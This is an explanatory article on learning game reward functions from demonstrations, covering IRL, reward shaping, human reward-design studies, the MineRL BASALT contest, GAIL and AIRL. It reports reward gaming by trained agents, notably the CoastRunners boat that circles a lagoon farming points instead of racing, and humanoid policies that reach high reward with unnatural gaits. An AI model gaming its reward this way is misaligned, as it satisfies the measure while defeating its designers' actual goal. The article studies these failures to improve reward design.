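# Learning reward functions from demonstrations in video games

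## What does it mean to learn a game's reward from demonstrations?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. In a video game, the reward is usually the score or the change in score from one moment to the next. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with recordings of someone playing and looks for a reward function that would explain the play. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each situation. An agent can then train on the learned function instead of the score. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the IRL problem in 2000.

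Games are convenient for testing this idea because they already have a score. A researcher can hide the score from the learner, fit a reward to the recordings, train an agent on that reward, and then use the score to grade the agent. *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (Tucker, Gleave and Russell, 2018) did this. It reported that agents given the score could beat people at 70% of Atari games at the time, while no IRL method had reached human level on Atari. Learned rewards have since become routine outside games. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes their use in training chat models, where developers mostly fit them to people's choices between two answers rather than to demonstrations.

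### The decision problem, on Catcher

Catcher, one of the games Tucker and colleagues used, is a very simple game. Blocks fall from the top of the screen and the player slides a paddle along the bottom. The player gets a reward of +1 for each block that touches the paddle and −1 for each block that hits the ground.

The standard mathematical description of such a game is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (in Catcher, the positions and speeds of the paddle and block), a set of actions (left, right, stay), a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after the player acts, a rule for where play begins, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the game got there. The process also has a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

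A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. One stretch of play under a policy is a trajectory, and its return is the discounted sum of the rewards along it:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a catch 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of a catch now. The goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Many methods estimate Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and playing as well as possible from then on. When the block is to the left of the paddle and falling fast, Q for "left" is higher than Q for "right".

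An agent that learns from the screen has to work out variables such as the paddle's position from pixels. After the usual shrinking and stacking of frames, an Atari game gives the agent 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers per step, compared with 376 for a simulated humanoid robot, a hard case by the standards of earlier IRL work. The reward also changes abruptly, from +1 to −1 if the paddle is one pixel too far to the right. Both facts make the reward harder to recover from recordings, because the learner must first find the few pixels that matter and then learn exactly where a small change in them flips the reward.

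### What "superhuman" has meant

The claim that agents beat people at games needs a yardstick, because 150 points is excellent in one game and dismal in another. For the Atari 2600, a home console whose games have served as a standard test since the early 2010s, researchers mostly use the human-normalised score:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Here "random" is the average score from pressing buttons at random, and "human" is the average score of a reference player. For the brick-breaking game Breakout, *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the usual reference scores as 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for the human. An agent that averages 150 points gets (150 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) ≈ 5.15, or 515%. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) follows the common convention of calling anything above 100% superhuman.

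The result therefore depends heavily on which human is used for comparison. *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025) uses another published set of references, in which the human scores 6,371 at the game Alien instead of 7,128. An agent averaging 6,700 would be superhuman by the first reference (105%) but not by the second (94%). The gap between an ordinary player and a great one is much larger. The usual reference scores come from a professional tester who, according to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), had practiced for two hours. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) applied the same formula to the human world records and found a median of about 4,400%, compared with about 200% for Rainbow, the leading agent it examined. With the record holder instead of the tester as the 100% mark, Rainbow's median fell to 4.2%, and it beat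 the record in two games.

Time limits make the comparison even less clear. Most evaluations stop a game after 30 minutes, while the record holders played for hours. In a game where a competent agent never dies, the score increases with playing time.

In 2020 the agent Agent57 outscored the human tester on all 57 games of the standard set, which the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) treats as the success of the Atari programme. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) objected that this was still far from superhuman and proposed world records as the baseline. In the 2025 comparison in *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, the agent LBC still averages only 76.67% on the record holders' scale, compared with 11,236% on the tester's.

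Some games are difficult even by the tester's standard if the agent has to learn from a modest amount of play. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, trained their agent Wayfarer on ten games known for slow progress, with one copy of the game running and 200 million frames of experience, roughly 39 days of continuous play. Its median score was 0.69 of the human reference and its mean was 0.54. On five of the ten games, the human did at least as well as every agent in the comparison, and no agent scored above zero on Pitfall!, a jungle platform game. Agent57 had already passed the tester on the same ten games, but with much more experience.

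For bigger games, researchers usually measure performance by matches against people. Sun and van der Schaar count both OpenAI Five, which played the team battle game Dota 2, and AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II, as superhuman. That is generous to AlphaStar, because DeepMind's 2019 paper claimed "Grandmaster level", the top league of ranked players, which is not the same as beating the best player alive. General-purpose language models not trained for the particular game are further behind. In *SpeedrunBench*, Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues (2026) had several of these models try to finish games as fast as possible, and none matched a human record. The closest run took 118% of the record time, on a level of the platform game SuperTux. The best run to the first badge in Pokémon Blue took about four times the record time.

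Many agents can therefore be called "superhuman" at many games, as long as the claim specifies which humans they are compared with. In nearly all of these cases, though, the agent could learn from the score or the result of the match.

### Copying, head starts and inference

People use "learning from demonstrations" loosely, for methods that do quite different things with a recording.

Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrator's actions without learning a reward. It labels each recorded frame with the button the demonstrator pressed, then trains a network to give that button a high probability. The method takes little compute and often works, but its errors compound. Suppose the recordings come from an excellent Catcher player, who is always near the block. The clone makes a small mistake and ends up on the far side of the screen with the block halfway down. The recordings don't show what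 to do there because the player was never in that position, so the clone is likely to make another mistake.

Stéphane Ross and colleagues quantified this in 2011, and Sun and van der Schaar restate the result. If the clone errs with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator visits, its expected number of errors over T steps can grow as T²ε. The growth is quadratic because the first slip can happen at any of the T steps, and in the worst case every later step is wrong too. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a game of a thousand steps, the clone would make about one mistake on average if slips didn't lead to further errors, but several hundred in the worst case. Catcher is fairly forgiving, since each new block gives the clone another chance to return to situations the demonstrator visited. A platform game is less forgiving if one missed jump leads to a room the demonstrator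 never entered.

A procedure called DAgger addresses the clone's drift away from the recorded situations, but it requires the demonstrator to remain available. The clone plays, the demonstrator marks which button they would have pressed in each situation it reached, and the clone retrains on the old and new data together. The bound then grows only as Tε. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, still list this drift among the main obstacles to relying on cloned policies. Tucker and colleagues cite two early Atari studies, from 2017 and 2018, in which plain cloning did badly, in the later one on most games. Even a perfect clone would only match the demonstrator, and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) note in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* that this kind of imitation does not generally aim to beat the expert.

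Recordings can also give a head start to an agent that still receives the true score. This helps most when points are rare. Lintunen and Machado count about 70 button decisions before a player reaches the first key in Montezuma's Revenge, and about 600 correctly ordered ones before the player of Private Eye picks up the gun. An agent that presses buttons at random will almost never get that far, so it has no points to learn from. A recording shows it how to reach them. Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations, a 2018 method that Tucker and colleagues credit as the first to use demonstrations in Atari games, works this way, and AlphaStar's training also began with human replays. But these methods still use the score to measure how well the agent plays, and without it the agent could learn only from the recording.

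IRL is for cases in which the score is missing. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish between learning how the expert acts and learning why. The learner guesses a reward function, trains a policy on it, compares that policy's play with the recordings, adjusts the reward, and repeats. One large family of methods makes the comparison with a second network, which learns to tell the demonstrator's play from the agent's. A learned reward can remain useful when the game changes. Suppose the paddle in a new version of Catcher moves half as fast. A clone that copies the old button presses will set off too late, but the rule "+1 per catch" is still right, and an agent can retrain on it. An agent with the right reward can also practise until it plays better than the person who made the recordings.

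All of that depends on having found the right reward, and recordings alone do not settle which one it is.

### Why many rewards fit the same play

Imagine a game of Catcher with ten blocks, each taking ten steps to fall. A perfect player heads straight for every block, waits underneath and catches it. A clumsy player catches three. Suppose the perfect player spends 70 of the 100 steps directly under a block and the clumsy one 20. The numbers are made up, but they show what three candidate rewards make of the two players (with no discounting):

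| Candidate reward | Perfect player's return | Clumsy player's return |
|---|---|---|
| +1 per catch | 10 | 3 |
| +1 per step spent under the block | 70 | 20 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 |

No player can do better than the perfect one under any of these rewards. This is trivially true of the zero reward, because every player ties. A learner that requires only that the demonstrator be optimal cannot distinguish between these rewards, even with ten thousand more perfect games.

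Agents trained on these rewards would behave differently. With the zero reward, an agent learns nothing. With the hovering reward (+1 per step under the block), it plays ordinary Catcher well, because staying under a block leads to catching it. But if the game had a button that froze the block in mid-air, the agent could stay under the frozen block and collect +1 per step forever without catching another.

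Early methods dealt with this ambiguity partly by trying to match the demonstrator's performance instead of recovering the true reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as catches, misses and steps under the block. A policy's expected return is then the same weighted sum of its expected feature totals. Abbeel and Ng showed in 2004 that a learner that closely matches the demonstrator's feature totals also closely matches the demonstrator's return, whatever the true weights are, as long as they are not huge. Gammelli and colleagues show that if the two lists of totals differ by at most ε, and the list of weights has length at most 1, the returns differ by at most ε. The learner therefore does not need to know which reward is correct. However, the guarantee covers only the original game. Tucker and colleagues note that the resulting policy will not surpass the demonstrator,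 and that it may do arbitrarily badly once the game's dynamics change, even if the reward stays the same. Ambiguity therefore matters mainly to someone who wants to use the learned reward somewhere else.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless in every game. Doubling every reward, for example, doubles every return and doesn't change the ranking of policies. Adding a constant to every step's reward also preserves the ranking if all games last equally long, but it can change the ranking if a player can end the game early. If the constant is +3, an agent would try to survive, and if it is −3, the agent might prefer to lose quickly.

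Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell found a much larger harmless family in 1999, in a paper on reward shaping, the practice of adding hints to a reward so that an agent learns faster. Choose any function Φ that gives a number, the potential, to each state. Then add to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ the amount

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Catcher, let Φ be minus the distance between paddle and block, measured in paddle widths, and set γ to 1 for simplicity. Closing the gap from four widths to three gives the agent a reward of −3 − (−4) = +1, and widening it back to four gives −1. When the agent catches a block and the next one appears five widths away, it receives −5, which it can recover by moving to the new block.

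The best policy stays the same because the additions cancel along any trajectory. Written out with their discounts, they are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the next, and the later terms cancel in the same way. This leaves −Φ(s₀) and a final term that discounting shrinks to zero (in a game that ends, one sets the potential of the final state to zero). The agent's actions don't affect the starting state, so every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount and the best policy doesn't change. The hovering reward is not a shaping term of this kind, because it keeps rewarding an agent that stays in place. Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse, that any added term without the potential form changes the best policy in at least one game.

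This helps designers, who can add hints to the reward without changing which strategy is best. But it limits IRL, because there are infinitely many potentials and perfect play looks the same under all of them.

### A demonstrator who makes mistakes

Real players are not perfect, and this turns out to help. Instead of demanding that the demonstrator be optimal, most later methods assume a noisily rational one, who is more likely to take actions of higher value but not certain to. Tucker and colleagues write the assumption as

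probability of action a in state s ∝ exp(Q(s, a))

where ∝ means "in proportion to". Say the block is to the left, and Q is 2 for moving left, 1 for staying and 0 for moving right. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the player goes left 67% of the time, stays 24% and goes right 9%. The learner then searches for the reward that makes the recorded button presses, taken together, as probable as possible. This is the core of maximum entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. The name comes from another route to the same exponential form: among all the ways of playing that match the demonstrator's average feature totals, pick the most random one, so as to assume nothing beyond what the recordings show.

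The zero reward is no longer automatically a good fit. It implies that the player presses the three buttons equally often, so 50 well-chosen presses in a row have a probability of (1/3)⁵⁰. A reward that made each of those presses 67% likely would make the same recording about 10¹⁵ times as likely. The noise also helps distinguish "+1 per catch" from the hovering reward. A player who idles while the block is high and then moves across in time loses nothing under "+1 per catch" (ignoring discounting), but loses a point per idle step under the hovering reward. Recordings with plenty of idling are therefore evidence against the hovering reward. And because the model allows for mistakes, the learner doesn't have to account for them in the reward. A policy that optimises the learned reward can do better than the demonstrator did, which Tucker and colleagues call a key advantage over the earlier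 methods.

Shaping still leaves the predicted play the same, because adding a potential lowers Q by Φ(s) for every action in state s, and a shift common to all the actions doesn't change their proportions. The scale of the reward, however, now affects the predictions. Doubling every Q in the example raises the chance of going left from 67% to 87%, so the learner will infer larger rewards from a careful player, whether or not the player cared more.

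The more worrying assumption is that mistakes are random, because people also make systematic ones. If a stiff joystick makes someone late for every block on the left, the reward that best fits the recordings may well be one in which those blocks are worth less, because the formula has no term for the joystick.

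## When is playing a game easier than writing its reward function?

Tucker and colleagues claim that demonstrating a behaviour is often easier than designing a reward function for it. They call reward design difficult for experienced engineers and impossible for end users. They don't test whether demonstrating is easier. They trained an agent on each game's true score and recorded eight trajectories of its play, so their demonstrations did not come from people.

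Some researchers have since studied how people design rewards, and others have collected human play on tasks that have no score. In the studies below, no one group of people did both, so any comparison has to draw on separate studies.

### A boat that never finishes

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained on the score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people understand the aim as finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. Clark and Amodei had assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well.

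The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat hits them. It learned to keep turning in a wide circle, timed so that it hit each target just as it reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

DeepMind (2020) described the boat's looping in CoastRunners as reward shaping gone wrong. The points for hitting targets act as hints towards the finish, but they aren't potential-based. Potential-based rewards would sum to zero over a lap of the lagoon (ignoring discounting), because the boat returns to where it started with the same targets available to hit. In CoastRunners, each lap instead adds three targets' worth of points.

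Clark and Amodei suggested demonstrations as one remedy, since nearly everyone who plays the game tries to finish the race. This seems right for an agent that copies people, but it is less clear for one that learns a reward from them. People hit targets on their way to the finish, so "+1 per target" and "+1 for finishing" both fit much of what they do. Passing the lagoon without circling is evidence against "+1 per target", but a learner can use that evidence only if it has already found that circling there hits more targets; otherwise, the demonstrations don't favor the right reward.

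A designer who has watched the boat circle in the lagoon for a minute could also change the reward, for instance by basing it on progress along the course. The difficult part was foreseeing the circling. In practice, most designers write a reward, train an agent, watch it and revise the reward, rather than trying to foresee such problems.

### What practitioners do with four numbers

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed people designing reward functions. They recruited 30 people with reinforcement learning experience from four US universities, mostly PhD students, and gave each an hour to train the best agent they could. Participants chose the reward function, the learning algorithm and its settings. They received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten.

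The task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the goal is to spend as many of them as possible not hungry. The agent stays fed only by eating at every step, and it can't eat while thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, which it can fix only by drinking at the water. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

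| Agent's condition | The task's own measure | One participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1.0 |

The participant explained these numbers as a ranking in which being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and avoiding thirst matters more than avoiding hunger. But the agent adds up the rewards over time. At the water, it can collect 0.3 on most steps and quench any thirst at once. If the food is nine steps away, an agent that sets out for it has about a 60% chance of becoming thirsty before it arrives, and it loses 1 for every step it spends both hungry and thirsty. The best policy under this reward is therefore to stand at the water and drink forever. The hovering reward for Catcher has the same fault.

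Most participants (53%) made some mistake of this kind, submitting a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout of the grid. More rewards were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners (83%) than when they were in opposite ones (47%), so a participant who happened to test an adjacent-corner layout could easily miss the problem. In all, 83% of participants ranked how good each condition was, as in the example, but only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate.

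Booth and colleagues also found that participants fitted their rewards to the algorithm they were using. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one of these algorithms, one participant's discarded reward gave 138,092 fed steps over 5,000 training episodes, and the submitted reward gave 1,031. In a separate experiment, they trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order).

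These habits are common outside the study too. In a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) judged in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that 13 of 19 published driving studies had added hints about how to drive, such as a penalty for changing lanes. That penalty would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

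Hungry Thirsty less clearly supports the claim about demonstrations. A correct reward was available and about as short as the description of the task: 1 when the agent isn't hungry, 0 otherwise. All the algorithms participants could choose were able to learn from it, but 97% of participants added hints anyway. The study is good evidence that trained people write bad rewards under time pressure, but weaker evidence that good rewards are hard to write.

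### Better tools for the designer

More recent work tries to catch bad rewards before anyone trains an agent on them. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of trajectories and says which is better in each pair. The designer then checks whether the reward function gives the higher return to the same one. If there are no ties,

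coefficient = (agreements − disagreements) / (number of pairs)

so 1 means full agreement and −1 the opposite ranking. In their example, a car can drive safely (return 10), stay parked (0) or crash (−50). A fourth option drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time, which is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. The reward therefore ranks a one-in-ten chance of crashing above staying parked, and most people would not. The other five comparisons agree, which gives (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

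In a test of the coefficient, 11 practitioners chose the better of two reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. When they saw only the reward functions' numbers, they chose the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. When they also saw the coefficient, they did so 93% of the time. However, the coefficient was based on a ranking that came from the task's true measure, so the ranking contained none of the errors a real expert would make.

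In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave another 11 practitioners a harder task: setting the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simple game in which the player lands a craft between two flags. All of them could see the return their weights gave to pairs of clips that an expert had already judged, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The size of the gap is very uncertain because the groups were so small (the standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points). The work was still tedious with the coefficient, as participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it. The researchers concluded that it would be better to fit the reward to the expert's judgements automatically, and then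 did so in several environments, including the racing game Gran Turismo 7.

The coefficient makes a reward easier to design, but only after someone has watched recorded play and judged it, so the process still takes more than writing down what one wants.

Another line of work has a language model write the reward as a short program, train agents on it, and revise it based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods of this kind on simulated robots. In one of its examples, a model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button, all of them valid code. An agent trained on the best succeeded 89% of the time, while an agent trained on the worst never succeeded. The researchers then tested 30 refinements to the procedure, and only four clearly helped.

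The researchers also watched what the agents did. On two tasks, walking and crawling with a humanoid robot, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward. Two of the researchers rated the videos and judged all nine unnatural. A policy scripted by hand to hop along facing backwards earned about as much reward as those nine. Two raters from the research team are weak evidence, though few people would probably call those gaits normal. Language models have made it easy to produce candidate rewards, but someone still has to look at the behaviour, and a person who can tell that a walk looks wrong may not be able to express why in code.

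### Minecraft tasks that no score captures

Minecraft, a game about exploring and building in a world made of blocks, has no score for how good a building looks. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, chose it for a contest on tasks that people can describe and carry out but can't easily score. They set four:

- find a cave
- make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it
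- build an animal pen next to a village house and lead two animals of the same kind into it
- build a house in the style of the village without damaging anything

A program with access to the game could check for running water, but "scenic" and "in the style of the village" are much harder to turn into a rule. The organisers supplied recordings of people doing each task, which captured the screen, key presses and mouse movements 20 times a second. They provided no reward function and let entrants use any method.

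Shah and colleagues avoided Atari because in many Atari games an agent that does the wrong thing dies or gets stuck, so simply trying to keep the game going leads to a decent score. Agents driven only by curiosity, which never see the score, often do well at these games. Shah and colleagues also cite a simulated hopping robot that reached about a third of expert performance on a reward that was the same at every step, because falling over ended the episode. In Minecraft, trying to keep the game going doesn't lead an agent to make a scenic waterfall. A good Atari result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that a method has learned what the player wanted.

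To grade the entries, judges watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and picked the one that did it better. A rating system called TrueSkill turned these choices into scores, much as chess ratings come from wins and losses. The scores are relative to the other entries, so they can't be compared between years. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, report the first contest, and Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, the second:

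| Year | Entry | Main method | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | KAIROS (1st) | Hand-written plan, image classifier, copied navigation | 0.67 |
| 2021 | obsidian (2nd) | Inverse reinforcement learning | 0.61 |
| 2021 | NotYourRL (3rd) | Imitation, after dropping a learned reward | 0.55 |
| 2021 | Organisers' baseline | Behavioural cloning | −0.21 |
| 2022 | GoUp (1st) | Hand-written scripts and object detectors | 0.73 |
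| 2022 | UniTeam (2nd) | Finds a similar recorded moment and copies it | 0.13 |
| 2022 | voggite (3rd) | Improved behavioural cloning | 0.06 |
| 2022 | Organisers' baseline | Behavioural cloning | −0.32 |
| 2022 | KAIROS | Reward learned from preference labels, plus imitation | −0.36 |
| 2022 | KABasalt | Aimed at a reward learned from preference labels | −0.38 |
| 2022 | Two human experts | | 2.17 and 2.43 |

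Of the six main prize winners, only obsidian used a method that recovers a reward. Its method, IQ-Learn, fits Q, the expected return of each action, directly to the demonstrations. Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so subtracting that discounted value from Q gives the reward. The agent doesn't need this step, because it can choose actions with a high Q.

NotYourRL's experience is more discouraging. The team trained a network to predict which of two clips was better, intending to use its output as the reward. They had no time to collect human judgements, so they labelled the clips by rule: human clips were better than the agent's, the agent's were better than random play, and later clips in an episode were better than earlier ones. The network matched these labels more than 80% of the time on all four tasks, but training on its reward didn't visibly improve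 the agent, and the team left it out of their final entry. They suspected that the network had learned to tell people from machines but not much about waterfalls or caves, and thought real human judgements would help.

In 2022 the organisers gave every team a better starting point, a network called VPT that OpenAI had already trained to play Minecraft. Two teams that tried to learn rewards from people's preferences won research prizes for their ideas, but finished slightly below the plain cloning baseline. The winning team wrote scripts for the parts of each task it could describe in code and trained networks to recognise things like caves and animals.

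The competition's rules account for some of this. The organisers retrained the finalists' agents for at most four days on a single graphics card, with at most ten hours of human feedback across all four tasks. Looser limits might have favoured reward learning. Even so, the recordings were good, people found the tasks easy, and most of the successful teams got further by copying the recordings or hand-writing rules for the agent than by inferring a reward from the recordings.

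Later researchers have found it convenient to return to explicit criteria. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) tests a new agent on worlds from the 2022 contest, using fixed criteria for success. The agent passes the cave task by entering a cave or ravine, and the waterfall task by placing the water and ending the episode with the waterfall in view. These checks are clear and easy to repeat, but they don't test whether the waterfall is scenic. Without that requirement, much of what sounded impossible to specify can be specified.

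### What recordings cost

In most games, the score already measures what the player is trying to do, so it can serve as the reward function. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observes that most research in the field reports results on benchmarks that come with a reward function. Someone who wants an agent to play Catcher well doesn't need recordings of people playing. Even in CoastRunners, a reward for crossing the finish line would be simple to write, although an agent that starts by pressing buttons at random might take a very long time to earn it.

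Recordings take people's time, however. Tucker and colleagues write that reinforcement learning needs millions of frames of experience and that collecting as many from people would be "prohibitively expensive". In *BEDD*, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) published the BASALT demonstrations as a dataset of 13,928 videos, with 26 million frames, or 361 hours of play. (The report on the 2022 contest mentions more than 600 hours.) The videos cover just four tasks, which took people between one minute and six and a half minutes on average. A well-funded group can therefore afford millions of human frames, but they are a lot to ask of the end user whom Tucker and colleagues had in mind. The KAIROS entry of 2021 also relied on about 82,000 images that people had labelled by hand.

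The players must also be good enough to demonstrate the task. The people who recorded the BASALT demonstrations already knew Minecraft, and in 95% of the recordings they ended the task themselves instead of dying or running out of time. Finding a cave is easy for such players. Demonstrations are harder to record when they require excellent play in a game that takes years to master, and impossible when no human can perform the behaviour.

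In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Borja Ibarz and colleagues made the related argument that judging play is easier for people than playing. A football fan can tell a good pass from a bad one without being able to play the good one. Their argument is specifically against demonstrations, since they accept that rewards are hard to write and propose an easier way to learn them.

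Judging can take longer than playing, though. The same BASALT dataset includes 3,049 comparisons between agents, which took 65 online workers 273 hours, or more than five minutes each. An average demonstration lasted 99 seconds. The workers also answered several detailed questions and explained their choice in writing, so just picking the better agent would have taken less time.

A bigger difficulty is that comparisons provide little information when both agents are bad. In the 2021 contest, judges called 80% of the pairs a draw. In 2022 the rate was between 27% and 44%, depending on the task, but the pool of judges had changed and the agents were better. An untrained agent wanders, and a person who watches two clips of wandering has no basis for preferring one. A recording of someone making a waterfall gives the learner an example of the goal straight away. That is a good reason to begin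 with some demonstrations and ask for judgements once the agent does things worth comparing.

### When each side is right

The village house best supports Tucker and colleagues' claim. An experienced player can build one in a few minutes, but the game doesn't track what makes a house good. Demonstrating is also attractive when the designer can't predict how an agent will exploit the reward function, as in CoastRunners. In that game, though, the recordings help only if the learner can infer what the players chose not to do.

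Catcher is the best case for writing the reward function instead of demonstrating play. The game records exactly the outcome the designer cares about, and the agent reaches that outcome often enough to learn from it. Many games are less clear-cut because the true goal is easy to state but hard to reach by chance. Designers then add hints to the reward, and most of Booth and colleagues' participants went wrong at this step. In such a game, a few recordings of play may help more than the hints, even if the final reward is handwritten. If the aim is to play better than any available person, a score or a judge will be more useful than recordings of ordinary players, which describe that aim poorly.

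Comparing the effort of playing with the effort of writing also leaves out the work of inferring a reward function from the recorded play. An agent can train on a written reward function right away, but a recording needs this extra step, which the BASALT teams mostly found harder than imitating the play directly.

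## Can a reward be learned by telling expert play from the agent's play?

The basic IRL loop is slow because the learner trains an agent on each reward it guesses, and each round of training in a video game can take millions of frames. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) proposed a method, usually called GAIL, that changes the reward and the agent together in small steps. A second network, the discriminator, compares the agent's play with the recordings. The design comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images while another learns to tell them from real photographs.

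One round of GAIL goes as follows:

1. The agent plays for a while with its current policy.
2. The discriminator trains on a mixture of the expert's recorded steps and the agent's new ones. Its output D(s, a), between 0 and 1, estimates the probability that action a in state s came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon's own formulas have D the other way up, high for the agent.)
3. Each of the agent's steps receives a reward that rises with D, such as −log(1 − D).
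4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy slightly towards higher reward, and the next round begins.

### What the discriminator rewards

Take the two Catcher players from earlier, and let the perfect one be the expert and the clumsy one the agent. The expert spends 70 of 100 steps under the block and the agent 20. If the discriminator sees only whether the paddle is under the block, the best it can do is

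D = expert's frequency / (expert's frequency + agent's frequency)

which is 70/90 ≈ 0.78 under the block and 30/110 ≈ 0.27 elsewhere. The rewards are then about 1.50 and 0.32, so the agent has a reason to move under the block. Once it spends 70 steps there too, D is 0.5 everywhere and every step earns the same 0.69.

If the agent overshoots and hovers under the block for 90 steps, D falls to 0.44 there and rises to 0.75 elsewhere. The agent then earns more reward for moving away from the block, even if hovering is the better way to play. GAIL therefore trains the agent to match the expert and gives it no incentive to play better, which is a limitation when the demonstrator is mediocre.

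Ho and Ermon derived GAIL from IRL. They showed that if the learner may choose any reward function, fitting a reward and training an agent on it produces an agent that visits each combination of state and action exactly as often as the expert does. GAIL aims for that match directly, but doesn't require it to be exact, because a few recordings leave out most of what the expert might do, and an agent that matched them exactly would have to avoid everything they leave out. It reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of frequencies, a smoother measure of their difference that is zero only when they are equal.

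Across nine simulated control tasks, GAIL usually did much better than behavioural cloning. On the hardest, making a humanoid walk, it matched the expert with every amount of demonstration data tested, while cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning needed less data on one task, which involved a reaching arm. GAIL can learn from few demonstrations, but it needed about as much interaction with the simulator as an agent that trains on the true reward.

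GAIL also doesn't produce a reward that can be reused to train a new agent. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a perfectly trained discriminator ends up outputting 0.5 for every state and action. A new agent trained from scratch on that output would learn nothing. The useful information was in the sequence of discriminators, each of which corrected the agent's behavior at that stage of training.

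### Keeping the reward

Fu and colleagues' method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), uses the same loop but builds a reward function into the discriminator:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent's current policy assigns to action a in state s. This probability is already known, so only f, a network that assigns a number to each state-action pair, has to be learned. The agent's reward is log D − log(1 − D).

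Suppose the block is to the left, f is still 0 for moving left, and the agent moves left with probability 0.25. Then D = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and the reward is log 0.8 − log 0.2 = log 4 ≈ 1.39. Substituting the formula for D simplifies the reward to f − log π, so the agent receives f plus a bonus for actions it rarely takes, which keeps it from settling on one button too early.

Suppose the expert and the agent reach this situation equally often. The expert moves left 67% of the time, like the noisily rational player in the earlier example, and the agent moves left 25% of the time. The expert then made 0.67/(0.67 + 0.25) ≈ 73% of the left moves in the data, so the discriminator's estimate of 0.8 was too high. Training the discriminator lowers f to log 0.67 ≈ −0.40, which reduces the reward for moving left to about 0.99. This is still the highest reward, so the agent moves left more often.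 The reward then falls, reaching 0.29 when the agent moves left half the time and zero when it moves left 67% of the time.

At that point D is 0.5, as in GAIL, but f still differs between actions. It is about −0.4 for left, −1.4 for staying and −2.4 for right. These values are 1 apart, as are the Q-values of 2, 1 and 0 in the earlier example. Fu and colleagues prove that f ends up as the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the expert's overall prospects in that state.

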